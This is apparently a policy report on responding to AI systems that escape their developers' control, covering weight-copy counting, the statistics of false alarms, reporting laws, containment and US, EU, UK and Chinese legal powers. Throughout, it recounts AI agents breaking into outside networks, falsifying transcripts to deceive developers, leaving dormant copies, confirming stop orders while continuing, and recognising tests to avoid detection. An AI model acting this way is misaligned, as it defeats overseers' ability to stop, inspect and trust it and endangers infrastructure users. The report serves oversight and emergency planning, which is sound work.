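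Investigators cannot work out how many copies of the weights exist by counting agents. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack, but many of them could have been using the same copy. Hugging Face could see a large number of short-lived computing environments from the outside, but could not tell what was behind them.

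To count copies of the weights, investigators need storage records, backups, lists of the people and cloud companies with access, and logs of large transfers. These can show that a copy exists, but they can't rule out one that a thief took on a drive or an engineer saved without recording it. The count is therefore a minimum, and officials should ask who could have made a copy as well as who is known to have one.

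### What a positive test result is worth

Most alarms about rogue systems will probably be false, and even a good test can leave officials unsure. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the reports a government receives about an AI escaping its owner's control are true. If the government's test flags 90% of the true reports and 10% of the false ones, only about 16% of the flagged reports will be true. Nobody has measured the actual rates.

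Out of 1,000 reports, 20 are real and the test catches 18 of them. The other 980 are harmless, but the test flags 98. That makes 116 positive results, of which 18 are real:

P(real | positive) = (0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.116 ≈ 16%

A minister who hears that the test is "90% accurate" could easily think there is a 90% chance that the threat is real, when the chance is about one in six.

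A one-in-six chance of a loss of control is too high to ignore. The government should have the developer preserve its logs and weights, pause the suspect model and cut its network access. It should quietly alert the people who defend critical infrastructure, and have a different team investigate by a different method. It should not delete the weights, publicly accuse another state, attack a foreign data centre or shut down national networks, because officials can't take those actions back and the chance that the alarm is false is still about 84%.

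There are 98 false positives for every 18 real cases, so an action is worth taking if the harm it prevents in a real case is at least 5.4 times the harm it causes in a false one. Pausing one model for a few days should easily meet that threshold. If a catastrophe is possible, the same calculation could seem to justify drastic action, but officials should first check whether a pause would provide most of the protection.

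A second test with the same error rates would raise the probability to about 62% if it was also positive, and lower it back to 2% if it was negative. These figures hold only if the two tests make their mistakes independently. If two teams trust the same falsified transcript, their results count as only one test.

The starting probability matters just as much. If power stations are already failing and suspicious agents are on their networks, 2% is far too low. If it were 20%, the first positive result would raise the chance of a real threat to 69%.

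A negative result is less reassuring if models can recognise tests. If half the systems that the test would normally catch recognised it and behaved well, it would catch only 45% of real threats. The chance of a real threat after a negative result would be about 1.2%, rather than 0.2%. That may still be low enough to end a pause, but perhaps not to stop monitoring the system.

### Who has to report an incident

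Governments can improve their chances of hearing early by making developers report. The European Union, California and New York have all passed laws that do this:

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
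| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

A voluntary code of practice under the EU Act sets reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. In California, a developer that finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Law firms disagree about who is covered by California's 15-day reporting duty. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) describes it as falling on large frontier developers, while ZwillGen applies it to all frontier developers, which matches the statute's wording.

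These laws might not have covered either of OpenAI's incidents. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* summarises as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Another clause covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue that the falsified transcripts met that test, but it isn't clear that they did. The EU's definition of a serious incident also depends on harm, such as death, damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure.

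California's deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident. If Australia had required a report within 72 hours of discovery, OpenAI would have had to send one by about 15 August. The government would have heard 26 days sooner, but still 58 days after the breach. A report to California would not necessarily have reached Canberra. SB 53 lets the state share reports with the US federal government but exempts them from public records requests. California will publish a summary report starting in 2027, according to CalMatters (2025). The US government's Super Intelligence Force is studying mandatory notification at the federal level.

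Thieves won't report that they are running a stolen model, and a laboratory in a rival state is unlikely to comply with another country's reporting law. California's SB 53 partly allows for this by letting members of the public report incidents. It also requires large developers to summarise for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, so officials might hear of a dangerous system before it causes harm, provided the developer has recognised the risk.

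Australia is considering a broader duty. On 10 November 2026 its government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare breach. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one as asking the government to "consider" mandatory reporting, with legislation planned for 2027. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* goes further, reporting that companies will have to disclose immediately when their models go rogue. Another recommendation is to explore ways to encourage companies to report near misses, such as legal protection for those that do. A near-miss rule could have covered the takeover of OpenAI's software store, which the company discovered six days before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

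## Stopping the system without losing the evidence

Officials can stop an AI system without destroying it. They can pause it, contain it, or keep its weights under guard.

Of the ways to stop a system, only deleting every copy of its weights can't be undone. Somebody can later restart a paused system, reconnect a contained one, or release weights that a government has retained. A pause can still do lasting harm if a hospital or power company relies on the system. Waiting is also risky, because officials can't recall copies that have already spread.

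Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing the system from neutralising the threat. The system may survive containment, but officials must remove its ability to operate freely before they reconnect anything. Otherwise, a hostile system might resume operating from dormant copies it left on scattered devices. To find those copies, investigators need evidence from the machines that officials are about to switch off.

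### What to save first

A computer loses the contents of its working memory when the power goes off, so if there is time, responders should suspend the agents, cut the network connection and copy the memory before they shut anything down. If the agents are attacking a hospital, responders should cut the power even though they will lose the evidence in memory.

Investigators then need the exact version of the weights, the agents' transcripts, the instructions and tools the agents had, and network records from equipment the agents couldn't reach. The weights alone won't explain an attack, because the same model behaves differently with different instructions and tools, but investigators need them to rerun the model and test an explanation. Investigators should also calculate a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. They can later use the hash to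 show that the evidence is intact, or to recognise an exact copy of the weights elsewhere.

No one should consider erasing copies before then, and erasing all of them is hard. Suppose five organisations hold the weights and each has a 95% chance of finding and deleting all its copies. The chance that all five succeed is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so there is about a 23% chance that a copy survives. With 20 organisations, that chance rises to about 64%. These figures assume that the organisations' mistakes are independent. If they all overlook the same backup service, even many confirmations are weak evidence that every copy is gone.

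The worst outcome can be for a government to delete all its copies of the system while others survive elsewhere. It would still face the system, perhaps in the hands of a thief, but would have no copy to test its defences on. Officials might also think the danger was over and end the containment. A government should therefore keep one sealed copy until it has good reason to believe that no others survive. It can erase its surplus copies sooner, to leave fewer to steal.

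### What stopping it would involve

A domestic company that has the system can usually pause it fastest. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that, since the Hugging Face attack, when an AI monitor flags dangerous behaviour, OpenAI staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This default is sensible because a mistaken pause is easy to reverse. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

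Monitoring can also miss an attack altogether. Anthropic tested its monitoring of Claude Opus 4.6 against 40 simulated attacks in ten trials. Half of the attacks were never caught, and only eight were caught every time.

The company's cloud partners would have to stop their copies too, and customers might need to switch to an older model. Because an OpenAI copy was overlooked in July, inspectors should use independent records to check any confirmation that copies have been stopped. If the weights are public, the company can stop only its own copies. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that experts doubt whether anyone could turn off all AI systems.

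If the system is in a rival state, only that state or its developers can pause it in an orderly way. Other governments can block its traffic, replace stolen credentials and disconnect vulnerable equipment. They should also save the attack records on their own machines, because the rival holds the rest of the evidence and may never share it. If the attacks stop, the rival may have shut the system down, but it may also have moved the system or told it to wait.

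A system on networks with no operator is harder to stop because nobody has a list of the machines it runs on. Gruetzemacher writes that a system would need data centres, networks, robots, factories and power supplies to operate worldwide. Some of these might be enough for it to survive in one region. Hosting companies, network providers, machine owners and foreign governments would all have to help stop it.

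Responders should copy an infected machine before wiping it, but the copy may not include the model's weights, because an agent can be a small program that sends requests to a model running elsewhere. A frontier model needs servers with a lot of memory, so responders could start by searching the relatively few machines able to run it. An absence of suspicious traffic afterwards would be weak evidence of success, since dormant copies produce no traffic. Officials should reconnect networks in stages and watch each one before restoring the next.

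When the system is in a friendly country, the host government can order the pause and send in inspectors. Other governments can restrict access to the system within their own territory, ask the host to preserve the evidence, and ask to see the inspectors' findings. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime provides a partial model. In criminal cases, it lets one member ask another to preserve stored data for at least 60 days while the requesting member prepares a formal request for the data.

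### Extreme measures against a rogue AI

The three measures in Vermeer's November 2025 RAND paper are meant for a rogue AI that has spread around the world, or is about to, and poses an imminent catastrophic threat.

The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, which would produce an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics and power grids on the ground. Vermeer doubts that the pulse would reliably disable the AI, because buildings shield the equipment inside them. The damage to power supplies could be enormous, and other nuclear states might mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate. If the AI survived, the pulse would also have badly damaged equipment that people needed to fight it.

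A global internet shutdown would disrupt finance, public safety, traffic control and industrial machinery. The internet has so many routes and owners that one country probably couldn't shut it down completely, and a capable AI might find a way around the disconnected parts. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

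Specialised AI tools would either compete with the rogue AI for computing power or find and remove its copies. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work. Their operators could give them whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal its computing power. The tools would also do less damage to infrastructure. But they remain highly speculative, and a tool that could defeat the rogue AI might itself escape control.

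Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to provide a reliable solution. He urges governments to plan with partners before a crisis and to put prevention first. His conclusion applies to the most extreme case, since he deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre. He expects more limited measures to be better when officials can identify specific targets.

Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, is more hopeful about preparation. For accidents, such as AI agents competing for resources faster than people can intervene, he recommends automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading on stock markets. Against an AI that resists, he recommends deliberate escalation. Officials would begin with closer monitoring and targeted isolation, then shut down networks and computing facilities and, as a last resort, cut off power and production.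 He also wants governments to strengthen supplies of food, medicine and electricity beforehand, partly because leaders are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know the country can survive it.

### Who would do the work

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, also for RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They warn that firewalls and malware detection may be insufficient, and that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. They want developers to prepare containment measures, write procedures for escalating an alarm and practise them regularly. They want governments to agree on a definition of loss of control, track computing resources and consider mandatory reporting. Much of the practical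 work would therefore fall to the company that had lost control of its system.

The US government appears to have done little public planning. The Future Society, a non-profit, reports that there is no federal plan for when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. Officials may have unpublished plans. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website, notes that the White House had finished a framework for reviewing models before release but had not published it by early August.

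In July 2026, Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would require large developers to be able to stop their models, and would direct officials to consider intermediate steps such as slowing a model down or disabling one of its abilities. Lieu argues that officials currently have no options between doing nothing and a shutdown with worldwide effects. The bill was still a proposal in October, although Curi reports that the idea of a mandatory kill switch had support from both parties and some of the industry.

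| Step | Who would have to do it under the bill |
|---|---|
| Order a shutdown | Department of Homeland Security |
| Carry out the order and notify users | The company |
| Preserve the weights and operating records | The company |
| Check that the company has complied | Department of Homeland Security |
| Remove copies from machines outside the company | Nobody |
| Warn foreign governments | Nobody |
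| Decide whether to delete the weights | Nobody |

The company would not have to preserve evidence until the department issued its order, which the department could do only after determining that an incident had occurred. By then the company might have lost or erased important records. The definition of an incident also excludes events during structured testing, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, though a lawyer could argue that the test was no longer controlled once the agents had left OpenAI's network.

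China has developed a system of emergency plans, institutions, procedures and laws since the early 2000s. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) argues that this system provides a foundation for managing AI risks. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has published a framework that recognises loss of control as a danger and calls for agreed guidelines on catastrophic risks. Neither document shows that Chinese officials have practised stopping a rogue system.

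Some American officials have rehearsed related problems. The *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, run by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, brought companies, federal agencies and international partners together for two exercises on cooperation during AI security incidents, the first in June 2024. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise closer to the present problem, in which players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier laboratory. The institute is a think tank, so this was not a government drill. OpenAI told Curi that its teams work through crisis scenarios too.

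### When containment is failing

The clearest sign of lost control is that the system carries on after the responsible person has ordered it to stop. The Eurasia Review opinion article *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* gives the example of a military logistics system that confirms a stop order while one of its agents keeps redirecting shipments through another service. Officials therefore need to check the shipments as well as the confirmation.

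They should also worry if computing use stays high after a shutdown, if an intruder quickly obtains newly replaced credentials, or if the agents' transcripts don't match independent network records. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* includes manipulation of human operators among its proposed warning signs, so a supervisor should also watch the people guarding the system and look into any unexplained request to loosen the restrictions.

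Quick action can keep a breach small. In the testing incident it disclosed in August 2026, AISI ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers, and it found no resulting real-world harm.

If a running system keeps defeating its restrictions, officials should switch off its machines before considering deletion, because stored weights do nothing unless someone runs them. Deletion becomes the only option when the government can neither protect the stored copy nor move it somewhere safer, for example because a hostile force is about to capture the building. If other copies are already circulating, deletion would keep this one from the attackers but leave the government without a copy to study.

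A government also has to prepare to delete the system's weights, because people destroy things badly in a hurry. When Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, staff shredded secret documents, and the Iranians later pieced many of them back together. Officials can reduce the risk of a botched deletion by encrypting the retained weights from the start and storing the key separately. They could then make the weights unreadable almost at once by destroying the key, if nobody had kept a second key or an unencrypted copy.

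## Legal powers to seize, freeze or delete a system

If a company refuses to stop its AI system or hand it over, officials need a law that lets them order it to do so. The United States has no law written for this purpose. The AI Kill Switch Act was still a bill in October, so officials would have to adapt laws that Congress passed to control munitions, radio stations and nuclear secrets. How well those laws fit depends on what officials want the company to do.

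| Order to the company | Most promising US law | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over information | Defense Production Act, Title VII | Strong for records, doubtful for the model itself |
| Stop releasing the model | Export controls | Strong against foreign access, weak against publication |
| Stop running the model | Communications Act, or emergency economic powers if the owner is foreign | Weak against an American company |
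| Hand over the weights | Search warrant | Fairly strong for a copy as evidence, weak for taking over the system |
| Destroy the weights | Settlement or court order | Weak unless the company agrees |

No court has ruled on most of these questions for a frontier developer, so the last column is an estimate.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the President direct private industry for national defence. Title I contains two main powers. The priority power lets the government require a company to fill its orders first for something the company already sells. The much broader allocation power lets the President distribute materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. Title VII lets the government collect information from companies.

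*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the priority power as well established but the allocation power as largely untested. It says officials used allocation to ration metals during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey of US powers by the legal research institute LawAI, however, finds no use of allocation since the end of the Cold War. On either account, officials have little recent experience with allocation, the power they would most want in an AI crisis.

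Most of the Act's powers may soon lapse. They were due to expire on 30 September 2026, but a stopgap spending law moved the date to 11 December. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) gives the new date, and the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) confirms that the President signed the law on 2 September. The administration has continued to use the Act since then. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) describes an October plan to use it to increase petrol and diesel production.

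Congress is considering a bill that would extend the Act to 2031 and limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April. The new limit might not matter much in an AI crisis, because the President can declare a national emergency himself. Congress could also pass another short extension, which Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists as a possible year-end outcome.

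### Handing over information

Section 705 of the Act lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Act requiring developers of powerful models to report on their training, test results and the security of their weights. President Trump rescinded the order in 2025, but the power remains.

LawAI considers the main legal objections to Biden's order weak. It also notes that the order was unusual, because the government had mostly used section 705 for one-off industry surveys and had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. Ball and Frazier (2026) read the power more narrowly in *Kicking the Tires*. They think it covers a company's books, records and properties, and that an order to submit a model for government testing does not fit any part of the Act.

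Officials could therefore probably demand what they need first, such as incident logs, test results and a list of everyone who holds the weights. They would have a weaker legal case for demanding to run the model. If the Act lapsed, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition regulator, could still require companies to provide confidential business information for an industry study, even if it did not suspect them of wrongdoing.

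Companies may cooperate anyway. Ball and Frazier note that the leading developers already let the government test their models voluntarily. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that an executive order in June created a voluntary 30-day process for government access before release, and that some AI executives now believe the government expects them to use it.

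### Stopping a release

Export controls are the fastest tool for limiting who gets a model. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends software abroad, and its definition of an export includes showing controlled software to a foreign national inside the United States. It can also impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by letter, without public consultation. In August 2022 it sent such a letter to the chip company Nvidia, restricting sales of certain chips to China and Russia. The government used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

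The controls generally do not cover software that is already freely available, so they are of little use once a company has published the weights. They also only restrict access to the model and do not give the government possession of it or the power to delete it.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President block transactions that involve a foreign country or foreign national. He must first declare an emergency that arises wholly or largely abroad. A President could use the law to stop an American company from selling access to foreigners, but it exempts "informational materials", and LawAI finds it unclear whether model weights count. Ball and Frazier think courts would probably reject using IEEPA to make American companies submit models for review.

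Courts have become more suspicious of broad readings of old laws. Under the major questions doctrine, they expect clear wording from Congress before accepting that a law grants a vast power. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court used the doctrine to strike down most of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs, which rested on IEEPA.

Secrecy laws are narrower still. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, but a developer can avoid this by never applying for a patent. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen with no access to government files. Officials could argue that a model able to explain how to build a nuclear bomb contains such information. No court has decided whether a model's weights can contain a secret in this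 sense, and the argument would not apply to a model that was dangerous because of its abilities in hacking or biology.

#### Free speech and code

A company that wanted to publish its weights could also claim protection under the First Amendment. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are orders that block publication in advance. In the 1990s, courts treated source code as speech and struck down export rules against publishing encryption software.

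The government would reply that people write and read source code to exchange ideas, but nobody can learn what a developer thinks by reading a trillion weights. LawAI suggests that this difference makes restrictions on weights easier to defend, though the question is unsettled. A company that wants to keep its weights private has a weaker speech claim, because a ban on sending them abroad would not block anything it meant to publish.

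The closest precedent for an order against releasing a model's weights is a 1979 case in which a federal judge temporarily barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after others published similar material, so it ended without settling the legal question. An order against releasing weights would face the same practical problem if another developer released a comparable model while the case was still in court.

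### Stopping a running system

It is harder to find a law that lets the government order an American company to turn off a model on its own computers. Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the President, in a national emergency, close or take control of devices that emit radio waves within a set range of frequencies and are suitable as navigational aids beyond five miles. LawAI thinks a lawyer could stretch this to cover data centres, but considers such a use unlikely and unprecedented. Section 606(d) covers wire communications, which fits the internet better, but it applies only if the President proclaims a war or threat of war.

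The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) gives the President more power if the system's owner is foreign. If a Chinese company were running a dangerous model on rented American servers, the President could try to freeze the company's interest in that system and forbid the American host to do business with the company.

Officials could act indirectly through Title I of the Defense Production Act, either by allocating scarce chips only to developers that met safety conditions or by ordering a developer to put other work first. LawAI calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of a law normally meant to increase production.

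If the companies are willing, a voluntary agreement under section 708 of the same Act is a more secure approach. The section protects companies from antitrust claims when they cooperate under an agreement the President has approved. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that Trump used it to bring munitions makers together. AI developers could use it to agree on a joint pause, which competition law might otherwise discourage.

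An order of doubtful legality might still bring about a short pause. Rozenshtein expects that a company facing an order under the Defense Production Act would obey under protest, since disobedience is a crime, and immediately ask a court to suspend the order. Courts can sometimes suspend an order within days. A few days might be enough to disconnect the system and copy the evidence, even if the government then lost the case.

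### Taking the weights

A search warrant is probably the simplest way to get a copy of the system. If AI agents have broken into somebody's computers, investigators can ask a judge to let them copy the weights and logs as evidence of a crime. They would need to show probable cause, and the judge could limit what they took. The company would normally keep its own copy, and a warrant for evidence would not obviously let an intelligence agency run the model for its own purposes.

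If the government wanted to take over the system, the Supreme Court's 1952 ruling in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* would be a legal obstacle. President Truman expected a strike by steelworkers during the Korean War, so he ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The Court ruled 6–3 that he had no authority to do so. In 1947, Congress had rejected a proposal to let presidents seize companies in labour disputes.

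Courts still rely on Justice Jackson's opinion in that case. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. The original Defense Production Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A company could therefore argue that Congress had deliberately taken away the authority the president was claiming.

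The government's best reply comes from Justice Clark, who voted against Truman. He thought a president could act alone in a grave emergency, but had to follow any procedure Congress had set for such a crisis. Congress has set none for an AI that has escaped control. A president facing deadly attacks would therefore have a better case than Truman had, and a much better case than a president who simply wanted a rival company's best model. If Congress did pass a kill-switch law, the president would have to follow its procedure under Clark's reasoning.

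The Selective Service Act, best known for the military draft, still lets the President take possession of a plant whose owner refuses an order for military supplies. To use it on an AI system, officials would have to persuade a court that a model is an "article" and a data centre is a plant. The law would also be a poor basis for shutting a system down, because it is meant for obtaining supplies.

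Even a lawful seizure could be expensive. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use, and the Supreme Court has held that trade secrets can be property. This duty would not usually block the seizure, because the owner can sue for the money afterwards. But the model's weights would be hard to price. A model that earns billions this year may be obsolete next year, and its market value could collapse once people learned that it was dangerous.

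### Destroying the weights

In several settlements with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), companies accused of collecting personal data illegally agreed to delete the AI models they had built with it. Deletion is therefore a recognised legal remedy, but in these cases the companies consented, the models were far less capable than a powerful AI system would be, and the harm concerned privacy.

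A judge might let the FBI remove a rogue agent's files from hijacked machines. In 2021 the FBI obtained court permission to remove malicious software from hundreds of private servers in the United States without asking each owner first. Such permission would not help with copies abroad or justify erasing the developer's original.

The US government might owe less for destroying a system than for keeping it. In 1941 the US Army blew up oil facilities in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese, and the Supreme Court later ruled that the government did not have to compensate the owners. The government could argue that a rogue model about to fall into an enemy's hands is like those facilities. That argument would be much weaker for a model that was already securely contained, because the emergency would be over.

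### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the US government threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, a frontier developer, because it wanted to use the company's system more freely, not to stop it. According to Anthropic's court filing, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy. That September the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

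At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that he would invoke the Act unless Amodei accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

Rozenshtein's analysis of the threat depends on what Hegseth was demanding. If he wanted the existing model without the contractual limits, the government could argue that it was buying the same product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that it sold no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the government has a slightly stronger case because the allocation power is broad.

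If Hegseth wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove its built-in refusals, the government's case would be weaker. A retrained model looks more like a new product, and the Act's regulations normally let companies refuse orders for things they do not supply. Rozenshtein compares this to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge in New York rejected one of those attempts, but the FBI relied on a much vaguer law, so the comparison does not settle whether the Act allows forced retraining. Forced retraining could also raise a free-speech claim if courts treat decisions about a model's behaviour as editorial choices.

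The courts never decided these points, because the Pentagon took another route. On 4 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws. Thubron reports in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that defence contractors must now certify that they are not using Anthropic's models in military work. Anthropic was reportedly the first American company to receive such a label. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by treating Claude as both a national security risk and a system so essential that the government had to compel access to it.

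Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation. She found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it and could state no basis for believing the company would sabotage its model, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

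On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the other designation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges accepted that the company had noble intentions, but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would design Claude to refuse military tasks. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not aimed at a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions.

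On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

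The September ruling concerns what the Pentagon and its contractors may buy and use. It gives the government no power to seize Claude or to stop Anthropic selling it to others, and other federal agencies can still use Claude. But the majority excused the Pentagon for skipping steps that the law normally requires before a designation, reasoning that those steps would not have changed the decision. If that reasoning stands, courts may excuse some procedural lapses by officials who act quickly against a developer on security grounds. Judge Lin's ruling shows that those officials can still lose if their own statements suggest they were punishing a critic.

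### The European Union, Britain and China

Other governments have different powers, and some are much broader than Washington's:

| | Who decides | What they can order | How fast | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | European Commission, through its AI Office | Documents, access to test a model, safety measures, withdrawal from the EU market | No fixed deadline; may hold talks with the company first | EU courts, usually without suspending the order |
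| UK | Ministers, under emergency regulations | Nearly anything Parliament could, including seizing or destroying property | Immediately; Parliament must approve within seven days of receiving the regulations | Judicial review |
| China | Internet regulator and other ministries; State Council in major emergencies | Changes to a public AI service, its suspension, network restrictions, requisition of property | No public timetable; probably very fast | Administrative review or a lawsuit, with little chance in security cases |

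The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its powers are clearer than anything in US law, but they concern whether a model may be sold in the EU. The Commission could make an American company withdraw a model from Europe, but the same weights could keep running in Virginia. The Act gives it no power to seize or delete the weights, and does not cover systems that governments use only for defence or national security.

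Britain has no general AI law, so in a crisis its ministers would turn to the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. The Act lets them make emergency regulations to seize or destroy property, with or without compensation. They may do so only if the emergency threatens serious damage to people, the environment or national security, and if existing law is not enough. The regulations expire after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. No British government has used this power. It could matter because Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer, is based in London, but it would not cover copies of the company's models held abroad.

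China has the most ways to pressure a company without a formal order. The Cairo Review lists model registration, cybersecurity reviews, control over computing resources and direct Communist Party channels. It calls the result "state steering" and argues that Beijing has little reason to nationalise its AI companies because it can already influence what they do. A takeover could also drive away the engineers who make the companies useful.

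### Whether a seized laboratory would still work

Researchers at American companies might leave too. jhallard, who did technical work at a frontier laboratory for a few years, argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that the government could take control of a company but lose what made it valuable. There is no fixed method for building the best models, so success depends on a small number of researchers, their unwritten knowledge and how well they work together. Many are already rich, some chose their employer for ethical reasons, and California law lets them move to a competitor.

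In jhallard's imagined scenario, the government first forces a company to hand over an existing model, which falls behind the best models within three months. It then demands a version that doesn't refuse requests. The staff deliver it, but take twice as long as usual. Senior safety researchers resign, investors become nervous, and the government has to guarantee the company's debts. By the end it controls a company no longer at the frontier. jhallard also offers some real evidence that talent alone is not enough to reach the frontier. Meta hired top researchers from its rivals with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, and by early 2026 had still not caught up with the leaders.

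The reply, which jhallard accepts, is that a sufficiently determined state can change the rules. It can pass new laws, declare an emergency and pay people to stay. It can also leave the existing managers in place, as Truman did when he told the heads of the steel companies to keep running their mills for the government. A new law can transfer ownership in a day, but the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on forced labour would make it very hard to order civilian researchers to keep working. Even if the government could compel them, unwilling researchers could do poor work without officials noticing.

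Partly for such reasons, The Cairo Review expects Washington to increase its control in stages. The government would first ask for reports and tests, then attach conditions to releases, and then draw the companies into classified work. It would consider outright nationalisation only if those measures failed or a crisis changed the politics.

The effect of losing staff depends on what the government wants to do with the system. If it wants to keep improving the system, it needs the researchers for years, and a hostile takeover could defeat that purpose by driving them away. If it wants to freeze or delete the system, it may need them for only a few days, to find every copy, explain the logs and hand over the encryption keys. An immediate walkout would then matter far more than gradual departures later.

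## The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two best models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. Both were back in use by 1 July. The episode is the most complete real example so far of a government quickly deciding that a privately owned AI model was so dangerous that it had to intervene.

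### Two months of warning

Officials already had a good idea of what the models could do. In April Anthropic had released an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected government and technology partners. *Fable's Return and Fallout* recounts that these included companies that maintain critical infrastructure and could use the model to find and patch flaws in their own software. *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a Financial Times article reprinted in The Irish Times, reports that Anthropic worked with officials on a controlled rollout. The administration had access to Mythos for several weeks before the wider release. Federal agencies experimented with it, and several officials worried that attackers could use it against targets such as the global financial system, The Irish Times reports.

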